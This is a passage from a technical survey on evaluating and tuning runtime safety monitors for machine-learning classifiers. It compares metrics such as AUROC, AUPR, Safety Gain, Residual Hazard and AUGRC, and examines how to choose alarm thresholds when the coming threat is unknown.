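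There is still a good case for threshold-free measures. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a single threshold is a poor basis for comparing methods in general, because each application needs its own. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would also keep these measures, but they ask testers to also report the miss and false-alarm rates at one threshold, chosen without the test outliers and applied to all of them.

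### What happens when errors are rare

Precision falls as errors become rarer, as the sign-reader example showed, but AUROC does not. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, 1% of them wrong, and its monitor has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 errors and 495 correct predictions, so its precision is about 15%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
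| Classifier wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Classifier right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are for errors, so precision is about 15%. A person who checks the alarms will find more than five correct predictions for every wrong one. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. The monitor may still be worth having, because only 0.11% of the predictions it accepts are wrong, compared with 1% of all predictions.

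Many researchers conclude from such cases that AUPR is the better measure when bad inputs are rare, but this claim is disputed. *What Information Matters?* argues for it, and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) also recommends AUPR for rare cases. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They found 424 papers that make it, 167 of them without a citation.

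Their argument starts from a way of writing both measures as averages. Pick a random bad input and set the threshold $t$ at its score. Let $\text{FAR}(t)$ be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, $A(t)$ the share of all inputs that trigger an alarm, and $e$ the share of inputs that are bad. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[\text{FAR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-e)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FAR}(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

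Apart from the fixed factor $1-e$, the only difference is the division by $A(t)$. Because $A(t)$ is small at high thresholds, AUPR gives more weight to false alarms among the highest scores.

For example, suppose a monitor ranks ten inputs and places the two bad ones second and fifth. Moving either up one place raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPR, rises from 0.45 to 0.70 if the second-placed input moves up, but only to 0.50 if the fifth-placed one does.

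The choice between AUROC and AUPR depends on which mistakes matter, and can't be made from the rarity of positive cases alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, and AUPR when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They also show that AUPR can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are common. If a sign classifier errs more in rain than in sunshine, choosing its monitor by AUPR could favour one that gets better at detecting errors in rain but neglects those in sunshine.

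For a safety monitor, misses are often serious and false alarms must be kept rare, so neither recommendation fits it well. The most informative number is the recall at the highest false-alarm rate the system can tolerate. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* reports recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%. McDermott and colleagues defend AUROC for comparing models, but at a precision of 15%, the person checking the alarms still finds that 85% of them are false.

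### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The group that compared OOD and OMS targets also wrote *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which measures a monitor by what happens to the whole system. The paper gives each state of the system a safety reward, which is low in a collision, for example, and a mission reward, which is high when the system is making progress. The safety return $R^S$ and the mission return $R^M$ are the sums of these rewards over all the steps that follow a prediction.

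They compare the classifier alone, $f$, with the classifier and its monitor, $(f,m)$, and with a perfect classifier, $f^*$. With $p(x)$ as the probability of an input $x$ in operation, the three measures are

$$\text{Safety Gain} = \int p(x)\,\big(R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \int p(x)\,\big(R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \int p(x)\,\big(R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big)\,dx$$

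Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the hazard of the classifier without a monitor. Availability Cost is the progress the system loses because of the monitor. Nobody can compute these integrals for a real road, so testers average over an evaluation set and estimate the returns.

For a classifier whose monitor should catch errors, the simplest estimate sets the safety return to 0 for a wrong prediction without an alarm and to 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 for a correct prediction with an alarm and 1 otherwise. The measures then reduce to counts. If $e$ is the classifier's error rate,

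$$\text{Safety Gain} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{n} = e \times \text{recall}$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \frac{\text{errors missed}}{n} = e \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} = (1-e) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

In the example with 10,000 predictions, Safety Gain is 0.009, Residual Hazard is 0.001 and Availability Cost is 0.0495. The system loses more than five correct predictions for each error it avoids. This ratio can't be determined from the recall or the false-alarm rate alone.

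The simple version treats all errors alike. Guerin and colleagues object that reading a 30 speed limit sign as 20 is far less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are dangerous, with a hazard of 1 each, and the other 80 are minor, with a hazard of 0.1 each, for a total hazard of 28. A monitor that catches all the minor errors and 10 dangerous ones has a recall of 90% and removes 18 of the 28 units of hazard. A monitor that catches 60 minor errors and all the dangerous ones has a lower recall, 80%, but removes 26.

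### The same monitor under different scoring

Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a small CIFAR-10 network with 79% accuracy, using images with altered brightness as threats. One monitor looked for outliers in the classifier's own activations, and the other in the codes of an autoencoder. Their thresholds rejected 30% of the training images. The table shows the results when the monitors are judged on detecting wrong predictions. Its last two columns are calculated from the other three.

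| Monitor looks at | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's codes | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier's activations | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The autoencoder monitor caught more errors and did a little better than chance. The classifier-based monitor reduced availability by half as much, but only because it raised fewer alarms. Its recall equaled its false-alarm rate, so it flagged right and wrong predictions at the same rate and did no better than random alarms. An engineer who cared most about availability might still choose it after comparing only the errors caught and the availability lost.

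Guerin and colleagues found that the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the other monitor when the target was altered images, which gave it a clear advantage. For errors, the choice between the two seemed to depend on how much availability was worth.

The next test used a driving simulator in which a car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. An object detector drew a box around each pedestrian it found, and the car braked if a box overlapped the danger zone ahead. The monitor raised an alarm and stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when boxes appeared or vanished implausibly. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, sun glare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways.

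| What the test scores | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time the car spends stopped | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual frames, the monitor catches about three quarters of the errors and rejects few good frames. But it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts driving time by 80%.

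The availability figures differ so much because the first scoring counts a false alarm in one frame as the loss of that frame only, while in the second a false alarm stops the car until the end of the run. A false alarm at frame 44 would make the car lose the remaining 176 of the 220 frames, or 80%. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less. The accident figures come from very few cases, since 15% of 53 runs is about 8 accidents, of which the monitor prevented about 4. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which a real car cannot do.

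In a third test, a drone had to find a safe place for an emergency landing, and the monitor checked each candidate area at higher resolution. With each area scored separately, Safety Gain was 0.805 and Residual Hazard was 0.195. With only the drone's final choice scored, they were 0.108 and 0.212. The first pair adds up to 1, so those figures are probably shares of the hazard. If so, the monitor removed 81% of the hazard in the first scoring and 34% (0.108 out of 0.320) in the second. False alarms can be dangerous here, because a drone that rejects every safe area opens its parachute wherever it is.

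### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures for their ODD, OOD and OMS monitors. The task is again object detection, and the network has to draw a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box, and they required the drawn box to fit the true one closely.

Counting whole images in this way avoids a weakness of AUROC in object detection. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) argues that AUROC and FPR95 can't account for unknown objects that the detector misses entirely.

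The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
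| OMS | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, at an Availability Cost of 0.311. Most of this reduction came from rejecting 41% of all images, since rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the hazard to 0.120. The network was still wrong on almost 18% of the images that the monitors accepted.

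The ODD and OOD monitors look especially weak here because this test scores them on catching wrong predictions, which they aren't meant to detect. On images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness, the OOD monitor caught far more errors. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OMS monitor stopped only 6% of those errors, while the OOD monitor stopped all of them, but only by rejecting every image. With the weakest noise, the OOD monitor still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68% of the images.

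Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. They also conclude that the availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical systems.

### Risk-coverage curves

The last column of the runway table is a standard measure in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Researchers in that field call it the selective risk, and they call the share of predictions that the system accepts its coverage. In terms of the simple measures for classifiers,

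$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \text{Safety Gain} - \text{Availability Cost}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{Residual Hazard}}{\text{coverage}}$$

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage. The following points come from a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, paired with Monitor A from the start of this section.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Residual Hazard |
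|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 93% | 5.4% | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 3.5% | 0.031 |
| 1 | 77% | 2.1% | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.1% | 0.007 |

An engineer who can accept errors in 4% of the answers the system gives would see from the curve that the monitor has to reject about a tenth of all predictions. Unlike Availability Cost, the curve doesn't distinguish between rejecting a correct prediction and rejecting a wrong one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any measure of loss, so serious errors can count for more. Guerin and colleagues object that the curve still can't represent the harm a rejection can cause, such as when the drone gives up a safe landing area.

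Averaging the selective risk over all coverages gives the area under the curve, AURC. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends it over AUROC for monitors that should catch errors, because AUROC doesn't account for how accurate the classifier is. Some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which errors it makes. If such a method adds errors that are easy to detect, AUROC rises even though the classifier has become worse. In the paper's large comparison, which took the classifier's accuracy into account, plain softmax confidence was the best method overall.

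Two years later, Traub and colleagues, several of them from the same group, found that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. Suppose a classifier makes 20 predictions and one is wrong. If the error is its most confident prediction, the selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one prediction, 50% when it accepts two, and so on down to 5% when it accepts all 20. The average of these risks is 18%. If the error is instead its 11th most confident prediction, the average is 3%.

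Traub and colleagues therefore average what they call the generalized risk, the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. This is the same quantity as the simple Residual Hazard. In the example, it gives an average of 0.05 for an error in first place and 0.025 for one in 11th place. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, the resulting measure, AUGRC, depends only on the classifier's accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for detecting its errors:

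$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The classifier in the table has an accuracy of 90% and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.92, which gives a value of 0.012. If the classifier's accuracy were 95%, a weaker monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 would still lower that value to 0.008. Ranking the two systems by AUROC alone would place the first one higher.

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on 5 of 6 datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC had scored one method as better than another that was more accurate and ranked its errors better, because the second method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

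### A better classifier can make the monitor worse

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used a driving simulator to test whether a monitor keeps catching the same share of errors when the network it monitors improves, an assumption that is easy to make when using a formula like AUGRC. The network was a controller rather than a classifier. It drove the car directly from sensor data, and a separate monitor used laser measurements of the surroundings to brake before a collision.

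The controller was saved at five stages of training, and each version was run through 2,400 scenarios. Every run with a crash was then replayed with the monitor switched on to see whether the monitor would have prevented the crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
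|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more when both did. Further training had removed many crashes that the monitor would have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who assumed that it still prevented the same share would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

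Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, but they don't estimate how often it does. Their car was still crashing every few kilometres, they followed only one training run, and their setup didn't allow the monitor to cause accidents by braking unnecessarily.

The same mechanism can also affect systems other than driving controllers, though. If a retrained sign reader makes 120 errors instead of 200, but its monitor catches only 60 of them instead of 150, then 60 errors get through, up from 50. Engineers who retrain a classifier therefore need to test it again together with its monitor, even if they haven't changed the monitor.

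## Choosing a threshold when the coming threat is unknown

Engineers have to set a monitor's threshold before they know which threats the system will face. A threshold that works well against fog may let almost every noisy image through. For a monitor that judges one input at a time, the result depends on what engineers want the threshold to achieve and which data they tune it on.

### Trying every cut

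The usual search needs a tuning set with correct labels. Dang and colleagues, who studied threshold choice in a large experiment, describe a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Run the classifier and the monitor on the tuning set, and record each score and whether the prediction was wrong.
2. Sort the predictions by score.
3. At every possible cut between neighbouring scores, treat everything above the cut as an alarm and compute the chosen goal.
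4. Put the threshold at the cut with the best value.

The better threshold depends on the goal. Suppose seven predictions have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the ones at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 are wrong. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three errors but also flags one of the four correct predictions. Raising it to 0.6 avoids flagging any correct predictions but misses the error at 0.4.

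### Four goals for the search

Research papers most often set the threshold at the score that 95% of correct predictions stay below, or 95% of familiar inputs if the monitor should detect unfamiliar ones. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but takes no account of misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) notes that with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data in OpenOOD, a monitor using this rule can miss from 32% to 91% of unfamiliar images.

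F1 and g-mean take both kinds of mistake into account. With $TP$ for errors caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

F1 doesn't include the number of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. This matters when a tuning set consists mostly of errors, which can easily happen because every image of a new class counts as an error. The following example has 900 errors and 100 correct predictions.

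| | Reject everything | A sensible cut |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 900 | 720 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 100 | 10 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| g-mean | 0 | 0.849 |

Maximizing F1 selects the useless monitor. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the condition behind this. If $e$ is the share of errors in the tuning set, the F1-maximizing rule flags a score $s$ exactly when

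$$\frac{e\;p(s \mid \text{wrong})}{(1-e)\;p(s \mid \text{right})} \ge \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Rejecting everything makes the right-hand side 0.9. Since errors outnumber correct predictions nine to one, accepting a prediction raises F1 only if its score is more than ten times as common among correct predictions as among errors. A weak monitor may produce no such scores. Lipton and colleagues also proved that if the score carries no information, flagging everything maximizes expected F1, however rare errors are. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) similarly concludes that as the share of positive cases approaches 100%, ranking by F1 becomes ranking by recall alone.

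With a good score, maximising F1 doesn't lead to rejecting every input, but the chosen threshold still depends on the makeup of the tuning set. The next table uses the two bell curves from earlier, centred on 0 for correct predictions and 2 for wrong ones. Each cell gives the threshold, then the false-alarm rate and the share of errors missed.

| Goal | 10% errors in tuning set | 50% errors | 90% errors |
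|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of correct predictions | 1.64 (5%, 36%) | 1.64 (5%, 36%) | 1.64 (5%, 36%) |
| Maximize g-mean | 1.00 (16%, 16%) | 1.00 (16%, 16%) | 1.00 (16%, 16%) |
| Maximize F1 | 1.69 (5%, 38%) | 0.84 (20%, 12%) | −0.14 (55%, 2%) |

Adding more images of new classes to the tuning set therefore lowers the F1 threshold, even if the monitor and the road stay the same.

The fourth goal is the lowest expected cost. If a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, a false alarm costs $c_{\text{alarm}}$, and $\pi$ is the share of predictions that will be wrong in use, the expected cost per prediction at threshold $\tau$ is

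$$C(\tau) = \pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,\big(1-\text{recall}(\tau)\big) + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{alarm}}\,\big(1-\text{specificity}(\tau)\big)$$

The expected cost is the simple Residual Hazard times the cost of a miss, plus the simple Availability Cost times the cost of a false alarm. Recall and specificity come from the tuning set, but $\pi$, the share of predictions that are wrong, should come from the expected conditions of use. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold for the two bell curves is 0.95 when 10% of predictions are wrong and 2.15 when 1% are.

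*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) gives the costs of two trivial monitors, which are useful baselines for the result. Flagging everything has a cost of $(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$, and flagging nothing has a cost of $\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}$. With 1% errors, these come to 0.99 and 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the best threshold, so the monitor helps only a little.

The cost formula also reveals a hidden assumption in g-mean. For the bell curves, the g-mean threshold of 1 minimizes expected cost only if $\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}$ equals $(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. If 1% of predictions are wrong, that means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In 10,000 predictions, the monitor would catch 84 of the 100 errors and reject about 1,570 correct predictions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the system, and the g-mean score does not show when it is unacceptable.

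The consequences of a monitor's errors are often hard to weigh against each other because they come in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, propose setting limits instead. The engineer specifies the smallest share of familiar inputs to accept and the largest share of unfamiliar ones to let through, then looks for the lowest error rate among the accepted familiar inputs. In their synthetic example, which required accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones, one of three ordinary scores couldn't meet both limits at any threshold.

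### Four ways to build the tuning set

Dang and colleagues tested how much the tuning data matter. They used the same three datasets and the same mix of nine threats (new classes, altered images and attacks) as Guérin and colleagues' comparison of targets. They applied four kinds of monitor (Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax confidence and energy) to two networks per dataset, which gave 24 monitors. They tested how well each monitor detected wrong predictions under one threat at a time.

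The evaluation set always contained half of the clean test images and half of the images with the threat. The tuning set varied:

| Tuning set | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| Clean images | Engineers know nothing about the threat |
| Clean images and the coming threat | Engineers know the threat |
| Clean images and the eight other threats | Engineers have only generic threats |
| Clean images and all nine threats | The coming threat is one of many they prepared for |

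The 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets gave 864 threshold searches. Plain F1 produced a threshold that rejected every evaluation sample in 116 of them, or 13%.

They then tried two remedies. The first, balanced F1, kept F1 but repeated samples of correct or wrong predictions, whichever were rarer, until the two were closer to balance. The second replaced F1 with g-mean. For all four tuning sets, balanced F1 gave higher recall, while g-mean gave higher precision and specificity.

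They also compared thresholds tuned for g-mean with thresholds set to keep 95% of correct predictions. The g-mean thresholds had higher recall, F1 and g-mean, but lower precision and specificity. A threshold tuned for g-mean should do well on g-mean, so the gain in F1 is more informative.

Thresholds were best under both goals when the coming threat was the only threat in the tuning set. Adding the eight other threats made them worse. With those eight in the set, including the coming threat made no significant difference, probably because its images were only a small part of the mixture.

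When nothing is known about the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on clean data with g-mean as the goal. Adding other threats to the clean images gave better results than clean images alone when they tuned for balanced F1, but worse results when they tuned for g-mean. They then compared the two better combinations. Clean images with g-mean did better when they judged the thresholds by g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the two did not differ significantly on F1 (p = 0.2).

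### Why generic threats mislead the search

To explain why more examples of threats did harm when they seemed likely to help, Dang and colleagues looked at the score distributions for the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the fast gradient sign method as the coming attack. Only the threshold changed, so the monitor's AUROC on the evaluation set stayed at 0.848.

| Tuning set | g-mean: recall | g-mean: specificity | Balanced F1: recall | Balanced F1: specificity |
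|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.971 | 0.549 |
| Clean images and the coming threat | 0.879 | 0.713 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Clean images and other threats | 0.613 | 0.843 | 0.937 | 0.649 |

With g-mean, adding the other threats raised the share of missed errors from 9% to 39%. The monitor gives high scores to many altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. At brightness factor 3, the strength used here, the network in Guérin and colleagues' earlier experiment still classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The search raises the threshold to avoid flagging such images, so many errors during the attack score below it.

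With balanced F1, the harm comes instead from threats that cause errors on images with normal-looking scores, which gives some wrong predictions low scores. Catching those errors raises F1, so the search picks a lower threshold, and the monitor rejects more correct predictions than it would if the threshold had been tuned on the coming threat alone. In both cases, the threshold is fitted partly to images that the system won't encounter.

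This example exaggerates the usual difference, because Dang and colleagues picked it for its large variation between tuning sets. They also suspect that clean data did unusually well here because the attacked images closely resemble the originals. Clean data might do less well with heavy fog.

The wider experiment is also limited by its images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and its networks, which were already old in 2024. The tests compare ranks, so they show which tuning set performs better more often but not by how much. An engineer can't tell from them whether knowing the threat is worth a month of data collection. The 216 combinations of monitor and threat also share six networks, so they aren't independent and the p-values are smaller than they should be.

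Tuning on clean data also requires the classifier to make enough errors there. At 93% accuracy, 5,000 tuning images contain about 350 errors, and a measured recall of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. At 99% accuracy, there are 50 errors and the margin is 11 points. Modern classifiers may be too accurate for this method unless the tuning set is very large.

### Monitizer: stating the goal in advance

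*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes monitors to a goal the user states, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of clean ones. The user supplies a network and its familiar data, and the tool generates threats such as noise, blur, rotation and attacks. It can also use other datasets as unfamiliar images. It includes 19 monitors and searches their settings at random, on a grid, or by following the goal's gradient. If the user names several threats, it tries different weights for them and shows the resulting trade-offs.

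A monitor must accept 70% of clean images, so it cannot score best by rejecting everything. In one test, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on a handwritten-digit network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The "Gaussian" monitor in the table models each neuron's normal activations with a bell curve.

| | Box | Energy | Gaussian | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits accepted | 91% | 97% | 71% | 83% |
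| CIFAR-10 photographs flagged | 0% | 17% | 99% | 2% |
| Japanese characters flagged | 1% | 31% | 91% | 15% |
| Digits with added noise flagged | 9% | 8% | 29% | 19% |
| Digits with inverted colours flagged | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison that makes the Gaussian monitor look far better is unfair, because the random search stopped at a much stricter setting for that monitor than for energy. The Gaussian monitor rejected 29% of clean digits, almost the full allowance, while energy rejected only 3%. When Azeem and colleagues instead tuned for Japanese characters, with a grid search for energy and ODIN, energy beat the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits.

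For a monitor with no setting except its threshold, such a search is unnecessary. Lowering the threshold can only catch more of the threat, so the best choice under a 70% floor is the threshold that just accepts 70% of clean images, whichever threat the user names. This is the 95% rule with a different number. The named threat matters for choosing between monitors and for tuning their other settings. Monitizer is useful for this because a monitor's performance can vary greatly between threats. The monitor GradNorm, for example, had an AUROC of 89% on digits with added noise and 0% on inverted ones. The user must still decide which threat to name, though, and Monitizer tests whether monitors detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong predictions.

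### Clean data in newer studies

None of the newer studies here repeats the comparison of four tuning sets, but several test parts of it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) agrees that engineers can't tune the balance between false alarms and misses without unfamiliar data, but can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate using only familiar data.

The familiar data used to set the threshold must not have been used to train the classifier. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data in 96 settings with images, text and documents, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rate on test data was 19.4%, compared with 10.0% when the thresholds were set on held-out test data. The test inputs were nominally of the same kind as the training inputs but varied more in the features that the monitors used.

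The tuning set also has to be large enough. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a study of failure detectors for robots, had only 20 successful runs for setting thresholds at a 5% false alarm rate. With so few runs, one outlier could raise the threshold considerably and lower recall. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests drawing many resamples from the tuning set, computing the threshold for each, and checking how much it varies.

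Even a well-measured threshold may work for one threat and not for another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tested one calibrated threshold on two groups of medical subjects. In the group whose samples came from a different measurement panel, the monitor accepted about 60% of correctly classified subjects but only about 20% of misclassified ones. In the group from a later period, it accepted more than 95% of both, although the classifier was wrong on 16% of that group.

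Sometimes no threshold will help, because the confidence score no longer separates correct predictions from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much accuracy improves when networks that classify satellite images reject their least confident 10% of predictions. The gain shrank to zero as the images became more corrupted, and rejection made accuracy worse for the most overconfident networks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that classifiers became confidently wrong as the inputs shifted further. A confidence threshold tuned on clean data can therefore work worst on corrupted or shifted inputs, where a monitor is most needed.

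### Synthetic outliers

If real threats aren't available, engineers can make artificial ones. The simplest are images of random noise or familiar images with small adversarial changes. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* compares both with a third option, which is to train the network without some of the classes in the training data and use those classes as outliers. The study repeats this with different classes and chooses the monitor settings that work best on average.

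| Monitor and its number of tuned settings | Random noise | Adversarial changes | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (1) | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| ReAct (1) | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| VRA (3) | 71.8 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| PLF (7) | 82.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

The figures are AUROC values in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. VRA and PLF reshape the network's activations before scoring them. The nearest-neighbours score hardly depends on the choice of outliers, while VRA's score drops 14 points with random noise. Held-out classes usually worked best for the two monitors with more settings, but the results on ImageNet were mixed. Using held-out classes also requires training many extra networks, 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

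These results concern a monitor's internal settings and its AUROC, so they don't show where to set the alarm threshold. Held-out classes seem a reasonable substitute when the expected threat is a new class, but nothing in the experiment suggests they would help set a threshold for fog.

Outliers that are too obvious don't help in choosing a threshold. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a monitor for a space launcher that caught the synthetic outliers at every setting its designers tried. The familiar data were more informative, because at one setting the monitor wrongly flagged 9 of 60 familiar recordings of one kind. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses synthetic outliers to train the network, then calibrates the finished model on separate held-out data. This is compatible with the advice to set thresholds on clean data,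 since the outliers can improve the score without being used to set the threshold.

### Thresholds that adapt in use

Several recent methods adjust the threshold during operation, because a threat can be observed once it arrives. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses Otsu's method, which divides the scores in each batch into two groups so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a sliding window of inputs, and neither method needs labels.

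Otsu's method always divides the scores into two groups, even when a batch contains only harmless inputs. If those inputs' scores follow a bell curve, the method puts the threshold in the middle and half the batch triggers an alarm. It suits benchmarks that mix large numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A monitor in a car on an ordinary road would also need to check that there are two groups to separate.

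Another approach adjusts the threshold as normal scores slowly change. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) monitors machines whose healthy scores shift with the load. It sets an alarm threshold from healthy data, then updates it with running statistics of the scores. A second threshold keeps very high scores out of those statistics. Otherwise, a lasting fault could gradually raise the alarm threshold until the fault was no longer detected.

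Balachandran shows that learning from unlabelled inputs can make a detector worse. Some detectors add their most suspicious inputs to a store of example outliers and compare later inputs with it. When real outliers were rare and came in bursts, the detector filled the store with harmless inputs between bursts. More than 90% of the store ended up being familiar inputs, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Checking each candidate against a fixed set of familiar data, instead of the growing store, prevented this.

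There is also a limit that no clever gate can remove. Suppose high scores become more common. The familiar inputs may have drifted, in which case extra alarms would be false, or outliers may have arrived that resemble the most unusual familiar inputs. Balachandran proves that the unlabelled scores can be identical in the two cases. If outliers make up a share $\pi$ of the stream and the false-alarm rate must stay below $\alpha$, then in the worst case recall can't exceed

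$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With 5% outliers and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, the limit is 69%. Balachandran's method estimates an upper bound on the share of outliers in the stream and adjusts the threshold accordingly. Where drift had made the old thresholds unreliable, the method lowered the average false-alarm rate to 4.2%, but its median recall was 67% of what a threshold set with the correct labels achieved.

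People can distinguish drift from outliers by labeling inputs. In *ASAT*, a person checks every input that the monitor flags and, to find misses, a random 20% of those it accepts. The system then estimates its miss rate, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the threshold that accepts as many familiar inputs as possible while missing no more than 5% of unfamiliar ones. It also retrains the score as labels accumulate. On streams of CIFAR-10 mixed with one fixed kind of unfamiliar image, it kept misses below 5%. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more familiar images than a system that adapted only the threshold.

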